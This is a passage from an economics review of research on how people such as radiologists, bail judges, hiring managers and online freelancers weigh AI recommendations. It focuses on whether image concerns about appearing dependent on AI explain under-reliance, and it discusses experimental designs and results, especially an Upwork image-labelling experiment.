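The other error is correlation neglect, which Agarwal and colleagues treat under the broader term "signal dependence neglect". The radiologist and the AI use the same X-ray, so the same shadow may influence both of their predictions. Suppose 10% of patients have the condition, and the shadow raises both predictions to 30%. If the AI's prediction reflects nothing she missed, her estimate should stay at 30%. If she treats it as an independent second opinion, her estimate rises to 62%. Even with the low weight that radiologists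 gave the AI, it would rise to 40%.

The radiologists did something similar. When the AI put the probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, although under the benchmark they would have lowered them. In 22.5% of assessments, a radiologist who ignored the shared information would adjust their estimate in the wrong direction, and in those cases seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists less accurate.

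An image motive could explain the low weight on the AI's evidence. A radiologist who doesn't want to look as if the software leads her might move her estimates only a little, even if she privately finds its evidence convincing. The harm from uncertain predictions is much harder to explain this way. In the cutoff model, a worker who fears a penalty for looking dependent switches too seldom, but the switches she does make improve her accuracy on average, so the fear cannot make her less accurate than she would be without the AI. Wanting credit for following the AI could do that, but then she would give its evidence too much weight. So poor use of information caused at least part of the problem in this experiment.

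Simple distrust of the AI is an unlikely explanation. Before they started, the radiologists saw figures on its performance and 50 example cases with its output, and afterwards only 16% thought it was inaccurate.

Whether image concerns added to the problem is less clear. Agarwal and colleagues mention no supervisor who would see the answers, but the radiologists had come through their hospital or the companies that gave them work, and the researchers recorded everything they entered. Nobody varied who could see what. Two other results bear on the question indirectly:

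- Some radiologists, chosen at random, could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy. In the cutoff model, a larger reward for accuracy makes λ smaller, so a radiologist with an image motive should have made better use of the AI. The bonus made no significant difference. This counts a little against a large image motive, although $120 may be small next to a professional reputation.
- Fear of liability might make radiologists raise their estimates when the AI suspects a problem but never lower them when it doesn't. The researchers rejected this idea because radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong. That leaves open a general reluctance to be seen following the AI in either direction.

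It's also safer to read the 0.26 weight as a summary of what the radiologists did than as a measure of how much they trust AI. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, tested the same kind of formula on 377 people who judged from photographs whether someone was over 21. Each person stated a probability, read an AI verdict of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their answer. People revised their beliefs most when the verdict contradicted a strong belief, and less when they had been unsure. The formula implies roughly the opposite, and it predicted the revised beliefs less accurately than two other rules. The radiologists saw probabilities instead of a one-line verdict, so this result may not carry over to them.

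### Judges and hiring managers

Bail judges decide about real defendants, whereas a radiologist in an experiment knows that the patient's treatment does not depend on her. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who receive an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant before trial. The judges are supposed to release most people while keeping down misconduct, such as missing court or committing a new crime. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have.

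A judge who releases more people will see more misconduct even if she chooses them well, so the researchers compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. They also had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, since nobody observes this. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so the researchers could extrapolate from how misconduct varied between strict and lenient judges to a whole group of defendants with similar risk scores.

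The study's 2023 working paper, set in a large mid-Atlantic city, found that overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the usual rate. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to override. The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm apparently did so by making good use of information it lacked. In a survey, these judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less successful judges gave more to demographic factors such as race.

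These results show very convincingly that some overrides are bad, but not why judges make them. Holding the release rate fixed rules out the innocent explanation that a judge prefers to detain more people, but not a motive that affects *which* people she detains.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants. If she released the 80 whom the algorithm ranks safest, 12 of them (15%) would commit misconduct. Instead, she detains ten of these people, who each have a 5% risk, and releases ten others who each have a 25% risk, which raises the expected number to 14 (17.5%). The calculation is the same whether she misjudged the risks or judged them correctly but detained the ten people whose release would look worst in the newspapers if something went wrong.

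Angelova and colleagues found that after hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the less successful judges became much more likely to detain other defendants whose risk was low, with no detectable change in misconduct. They interpret this as overreaction to a vivid but uninformative event. It could also reflect the judges' fear of being known for releasing the next defendant who commits such a crime.

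Public scrutiny can affect how judges use algorithms. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election were more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Judges may therefore worry more about looking soft on crime than about looking dependent on software. Concern for their image could lead them to override the algorithm wrongly in some cases and obey it in others.

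Hiring raises the same difficulty. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied managers who could overrule an algorithm's hiring recommendations. According to Angelova and colleagues, managers who often did so ended up with worse hires. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, writes that these overrides were often due to personal bias rather than legitimate private information.

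Managers who overrode the algorithm more made worse hires, which is good evidence against the view that they had useful private information and used it well. But a manager may also override the algorithm because her job is supposed to require an eye for talent, and always taking the top-ranked candidate would do little to show that she has one. She too would make worse hires, even without overestimating her own judgment. Colleagues normally learn whom a manager has hired, and comparing managers who override often with those who override rarely does not hold that audience fixed.

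### The same errors without much of an audience

Researchers can reduce the role of reputation by studying strangers online. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024; final version 2026), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, recruited 732 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Participants estimated the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. For half of the photographs, a randomly chosen group also saw an AI's estimate. The researchers told this group that the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best.

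On the images without AI help, Caplin and colleagues measured how often each participant was right and how confident they were on average. Somebody who puts the chance of being over 21 at either 80% or 20% is 80% confident in their answer. Calibration is then minus the gap between average confidence and accuracy, ignoring its direction:

calibration = −|average confidence − accuracy|

A person who is 85% confident and right 70% of the time has a calibration score of −0.15, and the best possible score is 0. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better (the typical spread among participants) benefited 20% more from AI help. People with low ability had the most to gain, but they also tended to be badly calibrated, which limited their benefit. The researchers calculated that AI would narrow the performance gap between participants nearly twice as much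 if everyone were well calibrated.

The participants had no manager and little reputation to protect, so image concerns are unlikely to explain much of this. The experiment is therefore good evidence that misplaced confidence alone can limit the benefits of AI. It doesn't show how much under-reliance at work comes from misplaced confidence, because people at work also have an audience. The experiment randomized who got AI help but not who was well calibrated, so well-calibrated people may differ in other ways, such as paying closer attention.

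An employer who asks workers how confident they are can mistake an image concern for overconfidence. A worker who is right 70% of the time looks overconfident if she says 90%, but she may privately think 70% and say 90% because admitting doubt is embarrassing.

Caplin and colleagues guarded against false answers with an *incentive-compatible* question, one that rewards respondents for telling the truth. They picked one image at random and paid a $5 bonus with a probability that was higher the closer the stated probability was to the truth. Under the standard version of this rule, the chance of a bonus is one minus the squared error. A participant with a 70% chance of being right has a 79% chance of the bonus if she says 70%, and 75% if she says 90%. Exaggerating this much on every image would cost her only 20 cents on average. That may be enough to keep an anonymous participant honest when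 she has no reason to exaggerate, but it would be a weak safeguard if her boss read the answers.

Average confidence can also hide the errors that matter most. Someone might feel 80% sure of every answer but be right on 60% of hard images and 100% of easy ones. If there are equally many of each, her average confidence matches her accuracy, so she gets a perfect calibration score. Yet on the hard images she would reject a recommendation that is right 75% of the time, when she should follow it because it is more accurate than she is. Caplin and colleagues report that their results also hold for finer measures of calibration.

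The evidence from professionals is weaker on this point. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, applied the same approach to the 227 radiologists from Agarwal's experiment. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, an increase of one standard deviation in calibration was associated with an extra gain from AI of 0.49 percentage points, nearly as large as the average gain of 0.52 points on the conditions and measure Martin used. With a finer measure, which compares confidence and accuracy within ten bands, the estimate was 0.36 points with a standard error of 0.31, so it could easily be due to chance. The pattern may well be real, but its exact size is uncertain.

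### Using the wrong weights

Someone can also judge overall accuracy perfectly and still make mistakes by treating every case alike, as people did when forecasting demand in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*.

A shop manager predicts sales of 100 umbrellas in each of two weeks, while the algorithm predicts 60. In the first week, her figure is higher because she knows about a festival next door, and the shop sells 100. In the second, she only has a hunch, and the shop sells 60. If she splits the difference both times, her final forecast is 80 and she is off by 20 each week. She relies on the algorithm too much in the first week and too little in the second, but these mistakes offset each other, so her average reliance looks sensible.

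An image penalty would lower her reliance in both weeks, so it can't explain why people followed the algorithm too closely when they had valuable information of their own. The two remedies that Balakrishnan and colleagues tested also suggest a cause other than image, since neither works by changing who is watching. One was the display of the algorithm's inputs. The other steered people away from averaging and towards departing from the algorithm only because of what they privately knew. It cut prediction error by 34%, more than the display did.

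Fixed weighting is therefore the easiest rival cause to distinguish from an image motive, provided the researcher knows when workers have private information. A researcher who did not know this and looked only at the weeks with no festival would see a manager giving a good algorithm too little weight, and could just as easily suspect overconfidence or image concerns.

### Beliefs or tastes

People might also avoid algorithms because they dislike them, even with accurate beliefs and no mistakes in combining evidence. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, adapted a model of gender discrimination to separate such a dislike from low expectations. In the model, an evaluator sees a piece of work, knows whether a human or an algorithm produced it, and has to approve or reject it. She approves it if

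expected quality ≥ *c*

where *c* is her distaste for work from that kind of source. Aversion is *belief-based* if she expects algorithms to be less able than humans, and *preference-based* if *c* is higher for algorithms.

Better information should shrink a gap caused by beliefs but not one caused by distaste. Suppose someone expects quality of 6 from humans and 4 from algorithms, and a piece of work looks like a 7 to her. If quality is hard to judge, she might weight her expectation and her impression equally, and rate the work 6.5 if a human made it and 5.5 if an algorithm did. If quality is easy to judge, she might give her impression nine times as much weight as her expectation, and the ratings would be 6.9 and 6.7. The gap due to beliefs shrinks from 1 to 0.2. A distaste worth one point would lower the algorithm's rating by one point in both cases. Aversion that disappears when quality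 is easy to judge must therefore come from beliefs.

Antoniou tested this online by asking people to mark answers to five economics questions as correct or incorrect. The questions were either objective or open to interpretation, and participants read that the answers came from human economists or from AI chatbots. They did not favour the human answers, so there was no aversion to AI to attribute to either preference or expectations. In theory, higher expectations of chatbots could have offset a preference for humans, but Antoniou found no sign of that.

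The task also differs from overriding a recommendation, because participants judged other people's answers and did not have to give up their own. Logg, Minson and Moore found that people were less keen on an algorithm when the alternative was their own estimate. A null result on chatbots' economics answers is therefore weak evidence of how a radiologist who has already made up her mind would respond to an algorithm's recommendation.

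Even if Antoniou had found a preference against algorithms, that would not have shown whether people worry about their image. The distaste *c* affects the decision in much the same way as λ, because both make someone turn down a source she knows to be good. A worker who dislikes taking orders from a machine and a worker who fears looking dependent on one would both keep rejecting its advice however much they learned about its accuracy, but only the first would still reject it in private.

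## Changing only what the evaluator can see

An experimenter can separate image concerns from the rival causes, without measuring any of them, by showing an evaluator some workers' AI reliance and hiding it for the others. All workers do the same task with the same algorithm for the same pay. In the cutoff rule *p* ≤ κ − (*e* + *u* + λ), visibility should change only the reliance penalty λ. If the experimenter randomly chooses whose reliance is visible, both groups will contain similar shares of overconfident and distrustful workers, so these traits can't explain a difference between the groups.

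This only works if visibility really does leave everything else alone, which is harder to arrange than it sounds.

### Judges before an election

Elections look like a natural test because they increase scrutiny of judges for a few months and then reduce it. Angelova and colleagues used elections this way in their study of bail judges and algorithmic recommendations. Their sample covers 38,953 bail hearings between November 2016 and July 2019. Of the 55 judges in it, 17 faced re-election in 2017. They compared how much these 17 changed around the election with how much the other 38 changed over the same months. This method, *difference-in-differences*, removes the effect of anything that influences all judges alike, such as a rise in crime.

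The two groups of judges heard similar cases. In both groups, 43% of hearings involved a felony charge and judges overrode the algorithm 23% of the time, according to the appendix to Angelova and colleagues. Over the whole period, judges released about two thirds of the defendants the algorithm recommended detaining. Judges facing voters followed more of these detention recommendations just before the election but returned to their usual rate soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

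Judges used the algorithm differently under scrutiny, but perhaps not because they worried about how using it would look. As Almog points out, their incentives changed along with their visibility. Near an election, more people are watching, and a judge who upsets them can also lose her job.

It's also unclear what the voters could see. They may hear whom a judge released, but they are unlikely to know how often she agreed with the software. A judge who detains more people to look tough on crime will match more of the algorithm's recommendations to detain, so she will seem to rely on it more even if she never reads its output. And if she releases someone against its advice, she lacks the cover that Albright describes. A cleaner test would be to publish the override rates of randomly chosen judges and keep the other judges' rates private, with all of them facing the same election.

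### Taxi drivers and their payment records

Randomly assigning visibility isn't enough either, as a study of taxis in Senegal shows. Drivers in Dakar typically pay the car's owner a fixed weekly rent and keep the rest of the fares. The owner can't see what the driver earns, so a driver who doesn't pay the full rent can say business was slow even if it wasn't.

Houeix (2026), in *Asymmetric Information and Digital Technology Adoption*, worked with a mobile money company on a system that lets passengers pay by phone. By default, it also shows the vehicle's owner every digital payment. To get the system, drivers had to share their owner's contact details, and many refused. Houeix offered it again to 433 of those drivers and randomly varied whether the owner would see the payments. Drivers knew which version they would get before deciding. Hiding the payments from the owner nearly doubled adoption.

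The drivers had a financial reason to keep their records private, although this comparison closely resembles a test of image concerns because the tool was the same at both levels of visibility and drivers used it less when someone was watching. In a separate experiment with 608 pairs of owners and drivers who had agreed to take part, Houeix varied what owners could see after adoption. When owners saw every payment, surveyors posing as passengers found the drivers on the road 38% more often, and owners reported 34% fewer rent defaults, though the estimate for defaults is less certain.

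Economists call what the drivers stood to lose an *informational rent*, money someone can keep because the other side doesn't know the facts. An owner with the records can tell whether a driver earned little because business was slow or because he didn't work hard, and can insist on the rental payment. The owner also can't credibly promise not to use the records to change the deal later. This holds even if the driver doesn't care what the owner thinks of him as a person.

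Researchers who want to attribute an effect of visibility to image concerns need to reveal information that the evaluator can use only to form an opinion of the worker. Money may still depend on that opinion, as when the evaluator decides whether to rehire the worker, but the information shouldn't help the evaluator enforce a contract.

### The Upwork experiment

In July 2025, Almog advertised a 30-minute image-labelling job on Upwork under the employer name BuildingAI. It paid $10, with a chance to repeat the task for $20. Applicants had to be freelancers in the United States with experience in data annotation or a related field. Without these requirements, the job would have drawn more people who might misread the instructions and more newcomers, who have unusual trouble finding work on such platforms. Most of the 450 people hired were established freelancers, and 81% had already earned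 over $100 on Upwork. One later withdrew their data, leaving groups of 150, 150 and 149.

Each worker labelled 50 blurred images, choosing from 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. Almog took the images from a public dataset by Steyvers and colleagues and used the two blurriest of its four versions. After picking a category, the worker saw the AI's recommendation. If it matched the worker's answer, the worker went on to the next image. If not, the worker could keep the first answer or switch to the AI's, but could not choose a third category.

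Showing the recommendation together with the image would have made it impossible to count switches. Asking for an answer first also makes it obvious to workers that the firm can count them. But people may treat advice differently once they have committed to an answer. Almog cites a study by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2023) in which people adopted algorithmic feedback significantly more often if they received it before forming their own view. The reliance rates on Upwork may therefore be lower than they would be with software that shows its answer immediately.

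All workers read the AI's true accuracy (85%) and a warning that it might do well on hard images but miss some easy ones. Without this information, their opinion of the AI would have depended on which of its mistakes they happened to notice.

Workers then learned that an HR specialist would review an anonymous profile of each of them. What differed was the information in the profile and, for one group, what workers knew about the specialist:

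| Condition | What the evaluator sees | What else workers read |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Final accuracy | Nothing more |
| Public | Final accuracy and how often the worker changed an answer after seeing the recommendation | Nothing more |
| Public with Information | The same as in Public | The firm has assured the evaluator that all candidates have a good record on Upwork |

The evaluator sees accuracy in every condition. If the Private group had no evaluator, a difference between the groups might simply come from being judged. The third condition tests whether reliance matters only because the evaluator knows little else about the worker. Workers in the two Public conditions behaved almost identically, so Almog combines them in the main results.

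All workers also read that the evaluator had been told to judge who would be most accurate in another session of the same task, with the same kind of AI help. Otherwise, a worker might have guessed that the firm wanted people who could also work unaided, which would have made it sensible to show independence from the AI.

### Pay and the second job

The $10 did not depend on accuracy or reliance, so the financial incentive came from the second job. A real HR specialist, also hired on Upwork, gave each worker a score from 0 to 100. Almog sorted the scores within each condition into ten equal groups, or deciles, from 1 (lowest) to 10 (highest), and rehired at random with

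P(rehire) = 0.2 + 0.02 × decile

The chance of a second job therefore rose from 22% in the lowest decile to 40% in the highest, and averaged 31%. Because Almog ranked workers within their own condition, the Public groups could not lose jobs by having a lower average score.

Rehiring only the top 30% would have created a stronger incentive, but Almog wanted a more representative group for the second job. Moving up one decile raised a worker's chance of getting the $20 job by only two percentage points, an expected gain of 40 cents. Workers didn't know the formula, only that the firm wanted to find its top performers and would use the specialist's feedback to choose whom to rehire. Almog acknowledges that the design relies on workers assuming that a higher score would help. They did want the work, since 135 of the 140 people offered it accepted within a week.

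Workers also knew in advance that 30% of them would get a second job, so using the AI could not reduce the number of second jobs. This was meant to reduce a different worry, that using the AI might help the firm replace them. Cullen, Li and Li (2025) argue in *Labor as Capital* that workers have good reason to hold back knowledge if employers can use it to train AI systems. A freelancer who accepts most recommendations might likewise fear showing BuildingAI that it needs only the software. If the firm had instead promised to rehire "as many people as we need", that fear could have lowered reliance in the Public groups even among workers who didn't care what the evaluator thought of them.

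The promise covered only one further job, so it can't have removed all fear of replacement. But BuildingAI recorded the switches in every condition, and the conditions differed only in what the evaluator could see of them. A worker who realized this had about the same reason to fear replacement in every condition.

### Why each worker saw only one condition

Almog could have had each worker label 25 images in private and 25 in public. Comparing people with themselves usually gives more precise estimates. Unlike the Upwork experiment, this design would also have shown whether a few workers changed a lot or most changed a little, and whether some relied on the AI *more* when the evaluator could see their reliance.

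Anyone who read both sets of instructions would notice the one thing that had changed and might then act as they thought the employer expected. Researchers call this an *experimenter demand effect*. A worker who sees only the Public instructions can't make that comparison.

The instructions can only have an effect if people read them, so Almog set a minimum time for each screen and measured how long workers stayed on it. Workers spent longer on the evaluation screen in the Public conditions, and longest in the condition with an extra paragraph. Reading times on the other screens did not differ significantly, so the Public groups were not just slower readers.

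### What a count of switches gives away

The evaluator in the Public conditions learned "how often each worker changed their answer after seeing the AI recommendation". This is a good measure of how often workers follow the AI, but it also contains information about their first answers.

In the Private group, workers got 55.3% of their first answers and 79.1% of their final answers right, and they switched on 30.5% of images. Each switch therefore added about 0.78 right answers on average. At that rate, if two workers both finish with 80% right, one who switched on 20% of images started with about 64% right, and one who switched on 40% started with about 49%. Even without the arithmetic, an evaluator can infer that somebody who changed a lot of answers probably got a lot wrong at first.

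A worker might therefore keep an answer to hide a poor first guess. That is still an image concern, but it is about looking unskilled at the task, and it could arise just as easily if the corrections came from a colleague or an answer sheet. Almog's third condition doesn't rule this out, because the evaluator can't judge from a good Upwork record how well someone recognizes bicycles in blurry images.

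An experiment could test this by showing the evaluator how often each worker's *final* answers matched the AI's, without saying how many of these matches were switches. A worker who was right from the start would then look the same as one who followed the AI, so a high figure would no longer show that a worker's first guesses were often wrong. People who fear looking dependent on the AI should still switch less than in the Private condition, while people who only want to hide bad guesses would have much less reason to avoid switching.

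Visibility can also expose laziness. A worker who clicks on any category at random and then accepts every recommendation will get 85% right, more than the Private group's average. This worker would look excellent to the evaluator in the Private condition, but in the Public conditions the profile would show switches on about 94% of images, since a random click matches the AI only one time in 16. Some of the fall in reliance could therefore come from people making a proper first guess because the evaluator could now tell if they skipped it, much as taxi drivers worked harder when owners could see their payments. If so, first answers should be more accurate. Almog found that workers in the Public conditions took about two seconds longer over their first answers but were not detectably more accurate, so hidden laziness probably explains little of the result.

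If visibility improves workers' first guesses, it may also change which images they and the AI disagree on. This affects the choice between the two measures of reliance. A worker who tries harder at first might get the easier images right alone and disagree with the AI only on hard ones, where she is less sure of herself. Her switching rate after disagreements would rise even if her cutoff stayed the same. Dividing switches by disagreements seems fairer because a worker can switch only after a disagreement, but random assignment makes the groups comparable on all 50 images, not on a subset that workers' own answers helped to select.

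Dividing by all cases avoids that problem and gives the figure the evaluator saw. But that figure falls when workers disagree with the AI less often, even if they are just as willing to follow it. A study should report both measures and the rate of disagreement in each group. If all three support the same explanation, the choice of measure matters less.

Finally, workers may switch to the AI's answer because they now see it themselves. Someone who took a blurry shape for a bear may look again after the AI suggests a dog and see the dog. Almog chose the task partly because it includes such cases, but they count towards reliance just as blind acceptance does. Asking workers, on a random sample of images, how sure they are of the AI's answer after a second look would help to distinguish switches based on their own judgment from deference to the AI.

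### Would workers hide human advice too?

Everybody in the experiment received advice from an AI, so a fall in switching doesn't show that people were reacting to AI in particular. People may dislike being seen to need help from anyone. Almog cites Chandrasekhar, Golub and Yang (2019), who found that the stigma of seeking information came mainly from what asking signals about a person.

The missing groups would do the same task with recommendations from people, at the same stated accuracy of 85%, again with reliance either private or public. The effect specific to AI would be

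(AI public − AI private) − (human public − human private)

where each term is the average reliance in that group. If visibility lowers reliance by four points with either kind of adviser, the result is zero, and the image concern is about taking advice in general.

Such an experiment would have to be much larger than Almog's. The standard error of 1.4 points in the Upwork study implies that reliance has a standard deviation of about 14 points across workers. With *n* workers in each of the four groups, the estimate from the formula above would have a standard error of 2 × 14/√*n*. By the usual rule, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error. If visibility lowered reliance by 4.3 points with AI advice and had no effect with human advice, the experiment would need about 330 workers per group, or 1,300 in total. If the effect with human advice were half as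 large as with AI advice, the total would rise to about 5,300.

In an experiment with 1,203 participants, Reif (2024) compared how people judge employees who get help from AI, from another source or not at all. Another experiment, with 497 participants, measured how people expected others to see them for using either an "AI" tool or a "dashboard" tool. Neither experiment tested whether anyone gave up a better answer. But adding the same comparison of labels to an image task would be an easy first step, as long as both descriptions of the software were true.

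### Does mentioning reliance make the AI look worse?

The Public instructions change what the evaluator sees, but they also draw attention to how often workers change their answers. A worker might suspect that the firm reports this because following the AI is a problem. In the screens that Almog reproduces, workers read that the specialist will see "both" accuracy and the frequency of changes, and that wording could suggest that both count. The next paragraph of the instructions, about judging expected accuracy, works against that impression.

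A worker could infer from this that the AI is less reliable than advertised, which would lower her estimate of κ and has nothing to do with her image. She could also infer that the evaluator disapproves of reliance, which would raise λ. The second inference does work through image concerns, but the instructions would have helped create the concern they were meant to reveal. Workers draw such inferences outside experiments too. For example, radiologists will wonder why their hospital has started reporting how often they override the software.

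The simplest remedy is to mention the count to everyone. In a revised Private condition, workers would read that the firm counts how often they change their answers but won't show the evaluator the count. Both groups would then pay about equal attention to switching and differ only in whether the evaluator saw the count. However, some workers may become suspicious when the firm tells them it won't share something.

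In another group, the evaluator could see an unrelated second figure, such as the average time spent on each image. This would test whether additional monitoring of any kind changes how people work. Kala and Lyons (2025), in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, varied surveillance at random in an online labour market and found no significant effect on average performance. But output fell significantly when the employer did not give workers' performance as the reason for the presence or removal of surveillance. Almog's Public instructions gave no particular reason for reporting switches, so it would be useful to test the effect of reporting an unrelated figure, also without a reason.

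Researchers could also ask workers, after the last image, how many of the AI's next 20 recommendations and how many of their own first answers would be right, and pay them for being close. If workers in the Public conditions expect 14 right recommendations and those in the Private condition expect 17, the instructions have damaged trust in the AI. If the answers are the same, damaged trust becomes a much less likely explanation.

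*Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of reasoning in research that included parents' demand for AI. In follow-up experiments, social information had little effect on beliefs about AI quality. The researchers concluded that it worked through social pressure rather than by changing how good people thought AI was.

A further question would measure the penalty itself. Workers could guess the scores that the HR specialist would give to three profiles:

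| Accuracy | AI reliance | A worker's guess at the score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 74 |
| 80% | 40% | 70 |
| 90% | 20% | 84 |

This worker expects to lose 4 points for 20 percentage points more reliance, or 0.2 per percentage point, and to gain 10 points for 10 percentage points more accuracy, or 1 per percentage point. Her expected λ is therefore 0.2. The researcher could pay for guesses close to the specialist's real scores. If image concerns explain the effect of visibility, the effect should be larger among workers who expect a larger penalty. The question would have to come after the task so that it doesn't influence how workers do the task. Some workers might then adjust their answers to justify what they had just done, so it would help to ask a separate group who had read the instructions but not yet seen any images.

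### Other experiments that vary who sees AI use

Few studies have varied the visibility of AI use and measured how users respond. The closest to the Upwork study is an earlier study by Almog, which gave 220 people on Prolific the same kind of image task. Everyone had to join a short video call at the end to learn whether they had earned a bonus for accuracy. Half knew that the caller would also review their AI reliance and compare it with the average. Both groups expected to meet a stranger on camera, so the call itself can't explain a difference between them.

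Reliance fell in that experiment as well, which makes it less likely that the Upwork result was a fluke or depended on the details of the rehiring offer. But the experiment can't resolve the doubts about what switching reveals, because it also measured reliance by counting switches and had no human adviser. It also introduces a new complication, because people who expect to be compared with the average may aim for what they think the average is.

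Some regulators now require creators to label content made with generative AI. *The Indirect Disclosure Effect*, by a team led by Ekaterina Jussupow, examines how creators behave when they know from the start that the audience will learn about their use of AI. Rhine-Main Universities' *When Transparency Changes Creativity* describes the underlying worry that labels meant to make the human contribution visible could weaken it.

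Labels that disclose AI use are harder to interpret as a test of image concerns than a line in an HR profile. Buyers may want a picture less if they know that AI helped to make it, whatever they think of the artist. An artist who avoids AI for that reason is protecting the picture's price and may not care about reputation. A study could separate the two motives by having the artist sell the picture anonymously, with the label still attached.

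## Reading the results: less reliance, lower accuracy, no better judgment

Upwork workers followed the AI less and got more images wrong when the HR specialist could see how often they switched. The change per worker was small. Over 50 images, workers made about two fewer switches and gave between one and two fewer right answers on average. The table lists all six outcomes Almog chose before running the experiment, with the two Public conditions combined.

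| Outcome | Private | Public | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches, as a share of all images | 30.5% | 26.2% | −4.3 | 1.4 |
| Switches, as a share of disagreements | 64.0% | 56.0% | −8.0 | 2.2 |
| First answers right | 55.3% | 56.1% | +0.8 | 1.2 |
| Final answers right | 79.1% | 76.4% | −2.7 | 0.8 |
| Seconds spent on first answer | 21.3 | 23.4 | +2.1 | 1.1 |
| Seconds spent deciding whether to switch | 10.1 | 9.4 | −0.7 | 0.6 |

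The standard errors account for 50 answers from one worker being weaker evidence than one answer each from 50 workers. Both falls in reliance and the fall in final accuracy are still at least three standard errors from zero, so chance is unlikely to explain any of them. Almog also compared each of the two Public conditions with the Private group and found nearly the same results. Reliance fell by 4.0 points in one and 4.6 in the other, and accuracy fell by 2.8 and 2.6 points. The effects stayed about the same from the first images to the last, so workers were not just reacting to instructions they had only just read.

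### Less willing to switch, or fewer chances to?

Together, the two measures of reliance show whether workers became less willing to switch or simply disagreed with the AI less often.

The rate of disagreement, found by dividing the first row of the table by the second, was 47.7% in the Private group and 46.8% in the Public groups. If Public workers had switched after 64% of their disagreements, as Private workers did, they would have switched for 30.0% of images. Fewer disagreements explain about half a point of the 4.3-point fall, and less willingness to switch explains the other 3.8 points.

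The two measures also help rule out extra effort as the cause. If participants had tried harder and given better first answers, switches would have fallen as a share of all images but risen as a share of disagreements. In the experiment, both shares fell.

### More effort or better judgment?

Workers can rely less on recommendations without losing accuracy if they give better first answers or reject only the bad recommendations.

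Public workers spent about 10% longer on their first answers, although this estimate is slightly less than two standard errors from zero. Their first answers were 0.8 points more accurate, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −1.6 to 3.2 points. A modest improvement is therefore possible, but any improvement was too small to make up for the lost switches.

In the earlier Prolific experiment, Almog compared answers by the same person at the same level of blur and found that ten more seconds on an image was associated with 2.2 points lower accuracy. Almog takes this as a sign that effort achieves little in this task. But people probably spend longer on images they can't make out, so the difficulty of those images may explain both the longer times and the errors. The Upwork comparison is better evidence because it randomly assigned who had a reason to take longer.

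Among public workers, accuracy was unchanged when they switched to the recommendation and lower when they kept their own answer. If they had become better at choosing which recommendations to follow, both should have risen, because they would mostly have rejected wrong ones. They also spent no more time on the decision.

In the November 2025 version of the paper, Almog interpreted the lower accuracy of the answers workers kept as a sign that their judgment had, if anything, become worse. The March 2026 version explains it as a prediction of the cutoff model, in which a worker who expects a penalty keeps more middling answers. The later interpretation is more careful, because keeping more of these answers can lower average accuracy even if the worker is as good as ever at telling strong answers from weak ones.

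However, neither result shows that workers used a cutoff. If they had given up some switches at random, accuracy when switching would also have stayed the same, and accuracy when not switching would also have fallen, because most of the extra answers they kept would have been wrong.

### Overriding the AI at random

Almog simulated the effect of random overriding. The AI raised Private workers' accuracy by 23.8 percentage points, from 55.3% to 79.1%. Almog reversed 14% of these workers' switches at random, which lowered their reliance to the Public level. This cut the gain to 20.4 points, close to the 20.3 points that Public workers actually gained.

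The simulation adds little to simple multiplication. Removing 14% of switches at random should remove about 14% of the gain, and 86% of 23.8 is 20.5. The comparison shows that each switch added about as many right answers on average in both groups, 0.78 in Private and 0.77 in Public. If Public workers had given up their least useful switches, the remaining ones would have added more on average.

Comparing gains also makes the Public workers look a little worse than comparing final scores does, because their first answers were slightly better and left them less to gain. Random reversals would have lowered the Private group's final accuracy by 3.4 points, to 75.7%, and Public workers got 76.4% right. The 0.7-point difference is smaller than one standard error, so "no better than random" fairly describes the switches they gave up, though they may have chosen slightly better than that.

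### Who reacted

Almog found no sign that the effect depended on gender, ethnicity, education, or previous jobs and earnings on Upwork, and concludes that it is a population-wide pattern. The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds, because comparisons between groups are imprecise. The standard error of the difference in effect between two halves of a sample is about twice that of the overall effect, or 2.8 points here. If reliance fell by 6 points in one half and 2 in the other, the 4-point difference would be less than one and a half standard errors, and Almog would probably have missed it.

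In the Prolific experiment, non-white participants did reduce their reliance more than white participants, by 9.6 points (standard error 4.4). White participants hardly reacted. Almog called this analysis exploratory. It was one of three such comparisons, along with gender and age, in a sample of 220, and the pattern did not reappear among twice as many workers on Upwork. The difference may well have been due to chance. But it could still be real, because the Prolific participants expected to appear on camera, whereas the Upwork specialist saw anonymous profiles. People who worry that others will judge them partly by their ethnicity would have had more reason to worry on the video call.

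### Who beat the algorithm

Every Upwork worker was more accurate with the AI's help than without it. This is a weak test when the AI is much more accurate than the person. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that such a person can improve simply by always following the advice, and that the more interesting test is whether the two together beat the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues, whose 2024 meta-analysis Almog cites, found that collaboration is especially likely to disappoint in decision tasks and in tasks where the AI already outperforms people, and the Upwork job was both.

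In the Private group, 24.7% of workers did better than the AI's 85%, compared with 18.5% in the Public groups. Almog describes this as losing one in four successful collaborators. But with only 150 workers in the Private group and 299 in the Public groups, the difference of 6.2 percentage points has a standard error of about 4.2, so it could easily be due to chance.

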